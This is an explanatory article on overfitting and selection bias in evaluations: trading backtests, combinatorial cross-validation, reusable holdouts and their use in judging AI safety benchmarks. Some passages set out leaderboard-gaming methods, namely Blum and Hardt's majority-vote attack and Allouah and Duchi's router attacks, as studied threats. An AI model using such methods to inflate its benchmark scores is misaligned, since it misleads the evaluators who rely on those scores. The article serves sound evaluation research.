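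The overall effects were small and mostly not significant, so the paper concentrates on advice about employment, where the differences by status were largest. GPT-4o mini used more positive language with users whose names suggested high status. Qwen-2.5 did the opposite, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. Abeliuk and colleagues corrected for multiple tests only within comparisons of individual words, and they say readers should treat the pattern across tasks as descriptive. They report the p-values for the first two results only as below 0.001. Multiplied by 54, each could be as high as 0.054, so we can't tell from the published figures whether either result would remain significant after even a correction for one measure.

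In the 40-category example, the choice of family has these effects:

| Family | Number of tests | Threshold (standard errors) | Gain needed with 50 prompts (points) | Prompts per category to detect a fall from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category named in advance | 1 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 340 |
| Four categories named in advance | 4 | 2.2 | 13.4 | 530 |
| All 40 categories | 40 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 830 |
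| All 40 under each of five scorers | 200 | 3.5 | 20.9 | 1,040 |
| Every pair of 11 models in 34 categories | 1,870 | 4.0 | 24.2 | 1,320 |

The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detection. The largest difference is between naming a few categories in advance and searching all of them. Beyond that, enlarging the family raises the threshold only slowly, so an evaluator who is unsure which family to use loses little by choosing the larger one. The choice can still decide a borderline result, as it did in the audit of SycEval.

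A reasonable rule is to count every comparison that could have led to the same claim. If the claim is that the new version is safer in some category, this includes every category under every scorer the evaluator looked at. An evaluator who would also have reported a deterioration should count each comparison twice. Checks on a result already chosen, such as scoring it again with a second judge, do not count, because they give a false finding another chance to fail. But if the evaluator would have reported whichever judge gave the larger gain, the second judge's score counts as another comparison.

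## What does combinatorial cross-validation test, and does it work on benchmark items?

The corrections described so far compare a winning result with the best of many chance results. Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV) instead tests the method of choosing the winner, by checking whether the candidate that does best on half of the data also does well on the other half. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proposed CSCV for trading strategies in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, partly because they distrusted the usual check on a single held-out period. CSCV needs no formula for the noise, but it needs the full results of every trial, including the discarded ones.

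### The procedure

1. Put the results in a matrix with one column for each of the N trials and one row for each observation, such as a day's return. All columns must cover the same days.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, S, keeping the days in order.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. In each split, the chosen half is in-sample and the other half is out-of-sample.
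4. Find the trial that performs best in-sample, for example the one with the highest Sharpe ratio.
5. Rank that trial among all N on the out-of-sample half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get a relative rank, ω, between 0 and 1.
6. Calculate the logit, λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is positive if the trial ranked above the median and negative if it ranked below.
7. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

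Only the sign of the logit affects the PBO, but the spread of the logits also shows how consistent the ranks are.

Four blocks give six splits, 12 give 924 and 16 give 12,870 (printed as 12,780 in the paper). Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 in most cases. With four years of daily returns, each of the 16 blocks covers three months, which is long enough to keep most links between one day's return and the next. The two halves are always the same size, so the rankings used to pick the winner and to check it are about equally precise.

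### An example with four blocks

Suppose an analyst has tried four trading rules over four years and treats each year as a block. To keep the arithmetic simple, the analyst ranks the rules by total return instead of Sharpe ratio.

| Return (%) | Year A | Year B | Year C | Year D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Rule 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
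| Rule 4 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Rule 1 has the highest total, but it owes all of its profit to year A. The six splits give these results:

| In-sample years | Winner | Return in-sample | Return out-of-sample | Out-of-sample rank (4 is best) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Rule 1 | 10 | −1 | 1 | −1.39 |
| A and C | Rule 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | −0.41 |
| A and D | Rule 1 | 10 | −1 | 1 | −1.39 |
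| B and C | Rule 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | +0.41 |
| B and D | Rule 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −0.41 |
| C and D | Rule 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +0.41 |

The winner falls below the median in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%. That figure describes the practice of picking whichever of the four rules has the best return. It isn't the probability that Rule 1 is worthless, and Rule 1 was the winner in only half of the splits.

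### How PBO behaves in simulations

Bailey and colleagues tested CSCV on simulated sets of 100 strategies, each with 1,000 daily returns. When no strategy had any skill, the PBO was close to 100%. When one strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other 99 had no skill, the PBO was between 70% and 80%. Raising the good strategy's Sharpe ratio to 2 lowered the PBO to between 10% and 20%. In the two tests with a good strategy, doubling the number of strategies raised the PBO a little, and doubling the number of days lowered it considerably.

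The first result, a PBO of 100%, comes from how Bailey and colleagues generated the data. They shifted each random series so that its Sharpe ratio over all 1,000 days was exactly zero. A strategy that gained in one half therefore had to lose in the other, and the strategy with the best first half tended to have the worst second half. They call this a global constraint and use it in their own derivation. Without it, strategies with no skill should give a PBO of about 50%, because the in-sample winner would be as likely to land above the out-of-sample median as below it. A reader who sees only the result could easily take 100% as the normal value for worthless strategies.

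Ordinary noise is not constrained in this way. The last column below shows the approximate PBO expected if each strategy has the stated true Sharpe ratio and its returns are otherwise independent.

| Sharpe ratio of the one good strategy | Days | PBO in the paper's simulations | Expected PBO with ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no good strategy) | 1,000 | Near 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 70–80% | 44% |
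| 2 | 1,000 | 10–20% | 20% |
| 0 (no good strategy) | 2,000 | Near 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 40–50% | 35% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0–4% | 5% |

When the good strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and there are 1,000 days of data, it ranks first in-sample in only about 15% of splits. In the rest, one of the 99 worthless strategies ranks first, and it is about equally likely to land above or below the median out-of-sample. A PBO of 44% can therefore occur with one good strategy among many bad ones.

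Bailey and colleagues also compared CSCV's estimates with a direct calculation of the same probability. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, and the largest was 9.9 points, when CSCV gave 24.7% and the direct calculation gave 14.8%. But the direct calculation assumed the same constraint, so the agreement is weak evidence of CSCV's accuracy on ordinary data.

A more natural test in the same paper used a random walk, a price series in which each day's change is independent of the others. The researchers searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day to buy or sell, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, even though the series had no pattern to exploit. Its PBO was 55%, close to what noise should give. The researchers then added a real effect by raising returns on the first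 five trading days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

PBO can also exceed 50% in real markets. Bailey and colleagues argue in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that when a price series has memory, overfitting leads to losses out of sample, not just zero returns. For example, a rule fitted to a price rise can lose money when the rise reverses. Benchmark prompts do not reverse this way, so 50% is the natural reference point for them.

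### Thousands of splits, but only one set of data

According to Bailey and colleagues, using 16 blocks estimates the PBO to within about 1 percentage point because there are so many splits. That would be true if the splits were independent. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that the splits reuse the same blocks, so their results are highly correlated. They also point out that CSCV does not fully preserve time order, since a half made of blocks A and C joins days that were not adjacent.

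The case of two candidates shows how serious the first objection is. The PBO is then the share of splits in which a different candidate does better in each half. With enough blocks, that share is close to the two-sided p-value of an ordinary test of the difference between the candidates. If they are equally good, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so, roughly, is the PBO. It averages 50% over many data sets, but a single data set could easily give 10% or 90%, and adding splits would not narrow this spread. The spread is narrower with more candidates, but still far more than 1 percentage point.

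Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection process if its PBO is above 5%. For two candidates, this amounts to an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. For larger sets, the rule has no such simple meaning, and a PBO of 20% or 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how much it would vary by chance.

### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) is a related method with a different purpose. It tests strategies that have to learn from past data, and it keeps information about the test period out of the training data. CSCV analyzes finished results and involves no training.

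Suppose a model learns to predict the return over the next five days. A training example from the day before the test period has an outcome that falls inside the test period. CPCV removes all training examples whose outcomes overlap with the test period, which is called purging. It also drops some observations just after each test period, called an embargo, because the effects of an event may linger. With 1,000 observations and a 5% embargo, it would drop 50.

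The analyst divides the history into groups and tests on every combination of a fixed number of them. With six groups and two in each test set, there are 15 combinations, and the analyst retrains the model for each. Every group appears in five test sets, so the analyst can assemble five complete histories of out-of-sample performance. An ordinary "walk-forward" test, which always trains on the past and tests on the next period, gives only one.

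In *Backtest overfitting in the machine learning era*, Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared these methods on simulated prices that included jumps, changing volatility and shifts between market regimes. CPCV did best, with a lower PBO and a better deflated Sharpe ratio than ordinary cross-validation, purged cross-validation without the combinations, or walk-forward testing, which was the weakest at preventing false discoveries. Because PBO was one of the measures, part of CPCV's advantage is that the strategies it selected kept their rank, which doesn't guarantee that they made money.

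For a safety benchmark, purging matters only if someone trains on part of the data. If a developer uses some of the prompts to train a filter for harmful requests and the rest to test it, the training set should not contain paraphrases of the test prompts. An evaluator who only compares finished scores needs CSCV.

### Choosing among safeguards

CSCV carries over most directly to a choice among models or safeguards that all answered the same prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) applied it to a similar choice in finance. It trained trading agents under different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), gave each setting a column in the matrix, and estimated the probability that the choice of setting was overfit. A developer could do the same with system prompts, training checkpoints or content filters. Each column would be a candidate, each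 row a prompt, and each entry would record whether the response was safe.

Suppose a developer tests ten system prompts on 2,000 harmful requests. Nine have a true unsafe rate of 10% and one has a true rate of 8%. If failures are independent, the 8% prompt will have the lowest unsafe rate on a random half of the requests about 70% of the time, and the PBO will average about one in six. If all ten prompts were equally good, the PBO would average 50%. In practice, the same requests tend to produce unsafe responses under several system prompts, which makes the comparison more precise and lowers the PBO if there is a real difference.

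This PBO describes a choice based on 1,000 requests, but the developer will use all 2,000 and pick the better system prompt more than 90% of the time. Bailey and colleagues recognize this problem and advise analysts to use twice as many observations as the choice itself requires. This is more practical for someone who can write more requests than for someone who has to wait for new market data.

### Slices need a different kind of split

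Harm categories do not fit as columns in the original method's matrix because they contain different prompts. Each row should be one observation shared by all columns, such as a day on which every strategy has a return, but the 17th prompt about fraud does not correspond to the 17th prompt about weapons. If an evaluator instead used whole categories as blocks, each category would be entirely in one half of the data, with nothing in the other half to compare it with.

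The solution is to split within each slice. This is a new extension of Bailey and colleagues' CSCV, so the arithmetic below is the only evidence of how it behaves.

1. Randomly divide the prompts in every slice into two halves, keeping the old and new versions' responses to each prompt together.
2. Calculate each slice's standardized gain on the first half and select the largest.
3. Rank the selected slice among all the slices on the second half, and record its gain there in percentage points. Break ties at random.
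4. Repeat with several thousand new random splits. The share of splits in which the selected slice ranks below the median is the PBO for slices.

The evaluator must select a new winner in every split. If the evaluator instead takes the category that won on all 50 prompts and measures its gain in each half, the category will appear to replicate even if its gain is pure luck. With an overall gain of 13 points, for example, the gains in the two halves must average 13 points.

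In the example with 40 harm categories, each half of a category has 25 prompts, and the standard error of a gain is 8.5 points. If nothing has changed, the best category on the first half will show a gain of about 19 points. On the second half, that category's gain will average zero, and the PBO will average 50%. The drop from 19 points to zero is easier to understand than the PBO and probably more useful.

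The harder question is whether the method can detect a real gain. It mostly can't with categories this small:

| True situation in the 40 categories | Prompts per category | Best gain on the first half (points) | Same category's gain on the second half (points) | Expected PBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 50 | 19 | 0 | 50% |
| True gains vary, with a standard deviation of 3 points | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40% |
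| True gains vary, with a standard deviation of 3 points | 200 | 11 | 4 | 22% |

A single large improvement is even harder to detect. Suppose the new version never gives an unsafe response in one category, down from 10%, and is unchanged in the other 39. That category will show the largest gain on the first half only about one time in eight, because any of the other 39 can beat it by chance. The expected PBO is about 45%, which an evaluator could not distinguish from 50% on one benchmark. A high PBO for slices therefore means the data are too noisy to identify the best category, not that every category is the same. The resampled threshold described earlier uses all 50 prompts in a category at once, so it is the better test of whether a particular gain is real.

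### Random halves and near-duplicate prompts

Prompts have no time order, so they don't need to be divided into 16 blocks. Random half-splits, like the 200 in the *SOTA or Luck?* check, serve nearly the same purpose. With 1,000 random splits, the PBO will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the value from all possible splits. Publishing the random seed lets others reproduce it exactly. Neither step removes the much larger uncertainty from having only one set of prompts.

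Blocks still matter when prompts resemble each other. In the earlier case, each category had ten templates with five prompts each, and prompts from the same template had a correlation of 0.5. If an evaluator splits these prompts individually, most templates will have prompts in both halves. A template that happened to favor the new version on the first half will favor it on the second half too. The two halves' gains then have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the new version is no safer on new templates, and the expected PBO falls from 50% to about 10%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the winning category is reliable, because the two halves share most of their templates.

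Keeping all five prompts from a template in the same half brings the expected PBO back to 50%. Keeping together translations or paraphrases of one request, or successive turns of one conversation, has the same effect. With ten templates in a category, each half has only five, so the comparison is noisy, which reflects how little independent evidence there is.

### What can make PBO too low or too high

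Because PBO depends on ranks, it changes with the set of candidates. In the four-rule example, suppose the analyst adds four rules that lose 5% every year. These never win in-sample and always rank in the bottom four out-of-sample. The in-sample winner therefore ranks in the top four of eight out-of-sample in every split, and the PBO drops from 67% to zero, even though the original four rules haven't changed. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding trials that are bound to fail for this reason. When a search improves a strategy in steps, they advise including only its final version.

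Leaving out trials can have the same effect. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good safeguards, for which the PBO averages 50%, and then shows an auditor the overall winner and nine others picked at random. The winner's lucky results are spread across the whole set of prompts, so it does well in most halves, and it now has only nine competitors. The auditor would find an average PBO of between 20% and 25%. CSCV does not need the number of trials as an input, but it still depends on a complete record of them. The software in *What survives honest evaluation?* enforces this by giving every recorded trial its own column in the matrix.

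A high PBO can also be harmless. If ten safeguards all have a true unsafe rate of 1%, the PBO will average 50% because none is better than the others, and the developer can safely use any of them. The high PBO rules out only the claim that the winner is better than the rest.

A low PBO does not mean that the winner is good. *What survives honest evaluation?* reports a search in which a language model proposed 100 trading strategies. The PBO was 1%, but the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 in the period used for the search to 0.18 in a later one. According to the study, the winner kept its rank despite losing almost all of its profit because most of the other candidates were losing money. In another search, the PBO was 80%, and the best strategy did later lose money. To avoid relying on rank alone, an evaluator can also report the winner's average gain on the second half and how often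 that gain was negative. Bailey and colleagues recommend the equivalent for trading, the probability of loss.

CSCV cannot detect an error that affects all of the data. The same study deliberately included a rule that used the next day's return, which no investor could know. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, so it passed the PBO test easily. A safety benchmark has the same weakness if a judge model scores one style of refusal as safe even when harmful details follow it. A safeguard that produces this style will score best on every half, and the PBO will be close to zero. The PBO will also be close to zero if a developer trained one checkpoint on the benchmark's prompts. No way of splitting the prompts can reveal how a model handles kinds of request that the benchmark omits.

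Finally, PBO stops working if people select for it. Bailey and colleagues call it a "gross misuse" to let CSCV guide the search for a strategy. In the two-candidate case, when the candidates are equally good, the PBO is below 5% about one time in 20, so a developer who compares 20 such pairs should expect one PBO to look excellent. Trying different groups of candidates, scorers or ways of splitting until the PBO is low has a similar effect.

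Recent software makes this easier. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* describes one 2026 tool that combines PBO with other statistics into a single score for display, and another that builds penalties for overfitting into the quantity the search optimizes. The first tool's score is a problem only if analysts use it to choose strategies. The second tool comes closer to what Bailey and colleagues warned about, because a search that optimizes a measure of overfitting can overfit that measure too.

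## Does a held-out set or a later period settle the matter?

CSCV cannot detect luck or errors that affect all of its splits, because every split draws on the same set of prompts. A stronger check is to test a finding on data that was not used in the search. If the evaluator does this once, for one finding, the result is free of selection bias. Reusing the data reintroduces the bias. In AI safety, a later test also often differs from the first in more than its data.

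### Why one clean test works

In the 40-category example, the luck that put one category first did not carry over to new prompts. A one-sided test at the 5% level on new prompts therefore gives a false alarm 5% of the time and needs no correction, whether the evaluator first searched 40 categories or 40,000.

If the evaluator tests all 40 categories on new prompts and reports the best, the original problem returns. Reusing a holdout can also mislead in less obvious ways. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each and labeled every record at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also correlated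 in the same direction in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both halves.

An evaluator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose nothing has changed in any of the 40 categories, and the evaluator splits each one into 25 prompts for exploring and 25 for checking. About ten categories will show a gain on both halves by chance. If the evaluator reports those ten together as the area where the new version is safer, their combined gain on the checking prompts will be about 7 points, or 2.5 standard errors. This gain doesn't confirm the finding, because the evaluator chose the ten categories partly by their results on those same prompts.

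### What happened to trading results afterward

In finance, the natural holdout is the period after a study's sample ends. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of share returns from 80 published studies. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. In the original sample periods, the portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, a gap of 56 months on average, and 58% lower after publication.

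The 26% is an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some traders may have learned of a predictor before publication and reduced its profit by trading on it. Chen and Zimmermann's 12% estimate for publication bias falls below this limit. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 points to investors acting on the research.

Peer review seems to have offered little extra protection. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, found that published predictors kept about half of their predictability after the original sample periods, about the same share as predictors a computer had picked from 29,000 accounting ratios by their t-ratios alone. According to *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, the drop in Sharpe ratio is 5 percentage points larger for each year later a strategy was published. More overfitting could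 cause this, but so could more money following published strategies.

Commercial backtests have done worse. Alpha Architect (2018) describes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted. The median fall in performance from backtest to live use was 73%. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with at least six months of later results. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

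That figure partly reflects how short the later period was. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even the true ratios would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The study also found that the more backtests an author had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest, which is harder to attribute to noise in the later period.

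### Five objections to holdouts

Bailey and colleagues gave five reasons for distrusting a single holdout, which apply to benchmarks to different degrees.

1. If the held-out data are public, the researcher has probably used them already. This applies to every public benchmark, because its prompts can end up in a model's training data. Private prompts avoid it.
2. Even a researcher who never touched the data knows how markets behaved in that period and may design the strategy accordingly. This is a smaller problem for benchmarks. An evaluator may know which topics give models trouble, but not how a new model will answer prompts that nobody has written yet.
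3. Small holdouts are unreliable, and a different one might give the opposite verdict. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. This applies strongly to harm categories, although 1,000 is not a natural limit. About 340 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in one chosen category.
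4. A large holdout takes data away from the design of the strategy. In a price history, it removes either the most recent data, which are often the most relevant, or the oldest, which make a poor test. Evaluators can largely avoid this by writing more prompts.
5. A holdout takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried.

The fifth objection is too strong for a holdout used only once, because the false-alarm rate stays at 5% however long the search was. But the length of the search still affects how convincing a passing result should be. If only one in 100 of the findings that evaluators test on a holdout is real, and the test detects 80% of the real ones, then only about 14% of the findings that pass are real. The objection applies in full if the researcher keeps testing new strategies on the same holdout until one passes.

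### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult a holdout many times. In a safety evaluation, it would work like this:

1. Whoever keeps the hidden prompts sets a threshold, such as 4 points, a noise level, and a budget for disagreements.
2. The evaluator explores a separate set of prompts freely, then asks about a quantity, such as the unsafe rate for requests in Spanish.
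3. A program calculates that rate on both sets and checks whether the difference exceeds the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If it does not, the program returns the rate from the exploration set. The evaluator learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If it does, the program returns the rate from the hidden set with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

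The noise hides the influence of any single hidden prompt, so the evaluator learns too little about the quirks of the hidden set to fit a finding to them. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points.

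Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires far more data than safety benchmarks have. Under the paper's theorem, answering 40 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.2 million hidden prompts, even with a budget of one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. An evaluator could get the same guarantee by writing a fresh batch of 370 prompts for each question, about 15,000 in all. Thresholdout needs less data than fresh batches only when there are more than about 3,000 questions.

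Small slices would also use up the budget quickly. With 50 prompts in each set and a true unsafe rate of 10%, the two measured rates will differ by more than 4 points about half the time by chance alone.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard with hidden answers is also a holdout that people consult repeatedly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how someone could exploit one without any skill. Suppose developers submit filters that label 4,000 hidden requests as harmful or harmless. An attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote of them for each request. Each kept submission is slightly more accurate than chance on these requests, and the vote combines those small advantages. By a normal approximation, 1,000 random submissions would raise the final score to about 61%, while accuracy on other requests would stay at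 about 50%.

The Ladder prevents most of this by saying less:

1. The organizer sets a step size, such as 1 point.
2. A developer submits a system, and the leaderboard measures its unsafe rate on the hidden prompts.
3. If the rate beats the developer's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard reports it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best.

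If the best rate so far is 8%, a version that scores 7.4% is reported as 8%, and one that scores 6.7% is reported as 7%. The attacker learns something only from the few submissions that set a clear record, and so has little information to combine. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, because that error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The same increase multiplies the Ladder's error limit by about 1.3, because that limit grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number.

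Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a machine learning competition on the website Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, but the competition had shown little overfitting for the method to prevent.

A developer with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

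An even stricter version can work well. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models and told them only whether each attempt beat the previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. Having 5,000 examples is realistic for a whole benchmark, but not for a single harm category.

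### How much harm does ordinary reuse do?

Early evidence on reused test sets was reassuring. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by imitating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but models mostly kept their ranks. The drops seem to come largely from differences between the old and new images, not from years of reuse. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of severe overfitting.

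Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested reuse directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random settings and picked the best using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as the random split of the data. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way, but a model tuned on the test set had an unfair advantage over one that was not.

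The language models in that study had at most 142 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Stable rankings also don't establish that a subgroup finding is real, because two versions of a model can keep their order on the whole benchmark even when a reported 13-point gain on one harm category is entirely due to chance.

Reporting a score for each category also makes reuse riskier. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the Ladder works because it reveals information only when a submission sets a new record. If a benchmark has many tasks and users weigh them differently, many more submissions can set a record under some weighting. In the worst case, the data needed grow exponentially with the number of tasks, until they reach the square root of the number of submissions.

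Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Every submission was a router that sent each prompt to one of two models at random, and a final router combined the successful ones by majority vote. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others.

| Feedback to the attacker | Final router ranked first on the reused prompts but not on held-out ones | Gap between reused and held-out scores, 90th percentile (points) |
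|---|---|---|
| Overall score, when it set a new record | 48.5% of trials | 4.1 |
| Score on each task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one | 95.2% of trials | 8.4 |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out prompts. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development has the same effect. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that the experience with single-score leaderboards applies to a safety benchmark that reports a dozen harm categories.

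### Private and dated safety benchmarks

The best-documented private safety benchmark is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading, with 1,000 per hazard category in each set. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts and request the rest. MLCommons also wrote reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting. MLCommons says the safety benchmark now covers English, French and Chinese, and that there is a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

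No one seems to have published a comparison of models' scores on the practice and official prompts. The sets are large enough that, with an unsafe rate near 10%, such a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1 percentage point overall, or about 3 percentage points in a single category.

The official prompts are also not fully separate from the practice prompts. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers wrote more than twice the number of prompts required, and MLCommons then split them into the practice and official sets. A model that does equally well on both has probably not just memorized the practice prompts, but it might still do worse on prompts by other authors. MLCommons' *Technical Users* adds that developers can take an online practice test on a random subset of about half of "the full benchmark prompt set".

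If that means the official prompts, developers can use half of the hidden set to choose between versions of a model. The effect on overall scores should be small. Suppose a developer has ten versions, all with a true unsafe rate of 5%, and submits the one that does best on those 6,000 prompts. If the versions fail independently, luck would improve its practice score by about 0.4 percentage points and its official score by about 0.2. Within a single category, the effect would be about 3.5 times as large.

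Prompts are harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer receives them during testing and could record them. Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions* reports that Google DeepMind is working with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others to pilot tests on protected hardware, which hides the prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluators.

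Other benchmarks rely on dates. LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, regularly replaces its questions, so a model cannot have trained on the newest ones. This protects a set of questions only while it is new. Allouah and Duchi's attacks on a fixed version of LiveBench produced a false winner in 76% of trials with overall scores and 88% with task scores. Scores from different dates are also hard to compare unless someone runs the older models on the new questions.

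### What a failed repeat can mean

A trading rule that loses money in a later period has failed at its purpose, even if the reason is unclear. A safety finding that fails to repeat is harder to interpret, because the developer may have updated the model, attackers may have invented new methods, or the evaluator may have switched to another scorer. Any of these can change the result even if the original finding was correct.

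Publication can make a safety finding disappear, much as it reduced returns in McLean and Pontiff's data. A developer who reads about a jailbreak can block it. If the vulnerability is gone six months later, the research may have led to the fix, and the original finding may still have been correct. Similarly, a safeguard that worked in March may fail in September because of an attack developed since, so the failure does not necessarily mean that its original score was inflated.

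An evaluator can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For a claimed vulnerability, the evaluator can run the old and new prompts on both the original and current models, then score all the responses with both scorers.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original model does no worse on the new prompts than on other topics | The finding was luck, or depended on the original wording |
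| The original model fails on the new prompts, and the current one passes | The developer fixed the vulnerability |
| The current model passes the old prompts but fails the new ones | The developer fixed only the known examples |
| The two scorers disagree about the same responses | The finding depends on the scorer |

This requires access to the original model. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek-R1 can still test CrowdStrike's claim on the same weights, but if a model is available only through its developer's service, the comparison becomes impossible once the developer withdraws that version.

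### Splitting a small slice

Without new prompts, an evaluator can find a subgroup in one part of the data and estimate its effect in the other, which statisticians call honest splitting. This is costly for small slices. Suppose one of 40 categories has truly improved by four standard errors, for example from an unsafe rate of 10% to 2% with about 275 prompts, and the rest are unchanged. These are the approximate chances of finding and confirming that improvement:

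| Procedure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Test all 40 categories on all the prompts, with a Bonferroni correction | 84% |
| Choose the best category on half of the prompts and test it on the other half | 64% |
| Choose the best category on all the prompts and test it on an equal number of new ones | 94% |

Splitting does worst because it uses only half the prompts to choose the category and the other half to test it. The new prompts give the best result, and the evaluator has to write them for only one category.

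Another approach is to use all the data both to find the subgroups and to estimate their effects, but shrink the estimates. Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025) studied this for clinical trials in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how large the differences between subgroups are likely to be, and updates it with the data. They found that if the prior favored small differences, the intervals contained the true effects about as often as they should, even though the same data had determined the subgroups. This was also more efficient than splitting the data. With a flat prior, which treats huge differences as no less plausible than small ones, the intervals were much too optimistic.

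The earlier example of varying gains shows why. The best category had a measured gain of about 15 points, of which about 3 were real. With a flat prior, the 95% interval for that category runs from about 3 to 27 points, and such intervals would contain the true gain only about half the time. With a prior that matches the true variation between categories, the interval runs from about −2 to 8. The narrower interval is reliable only if the prior is roughly right, and 40 noisy categories provide limited evidence for choosing one.

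Alam and colleagues also noticed that the most obvious rule for choosing subgroups, looking for the largest differences between them, tends to favor those with the most uncertain effects. These subgroups are less likely to hold up in a later study.

### What makes new prompts a replication

New prompts are a weak test if they come from the same source as the old ones. A language model that writes prompts about fraud may keep reusing the same few scenarios and phrases. If the new version of the tested model happens to handle those phrases well, it will show the same gain on every batch, and the evaluator will mistake that for a general improvement on fraud.

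More prompts do not solve this. Suppose each author, human or machine, has habits that typically shift the measured gain in a category by 4 points, up or down.

| Authors | Prompts in total | Standard error of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 |

With one author, the error cannot fall below 4 points. The usual formula omits this limit and would give 1.3 points for 1,000 prompts, so an evaluator relying on it would be far too confident.

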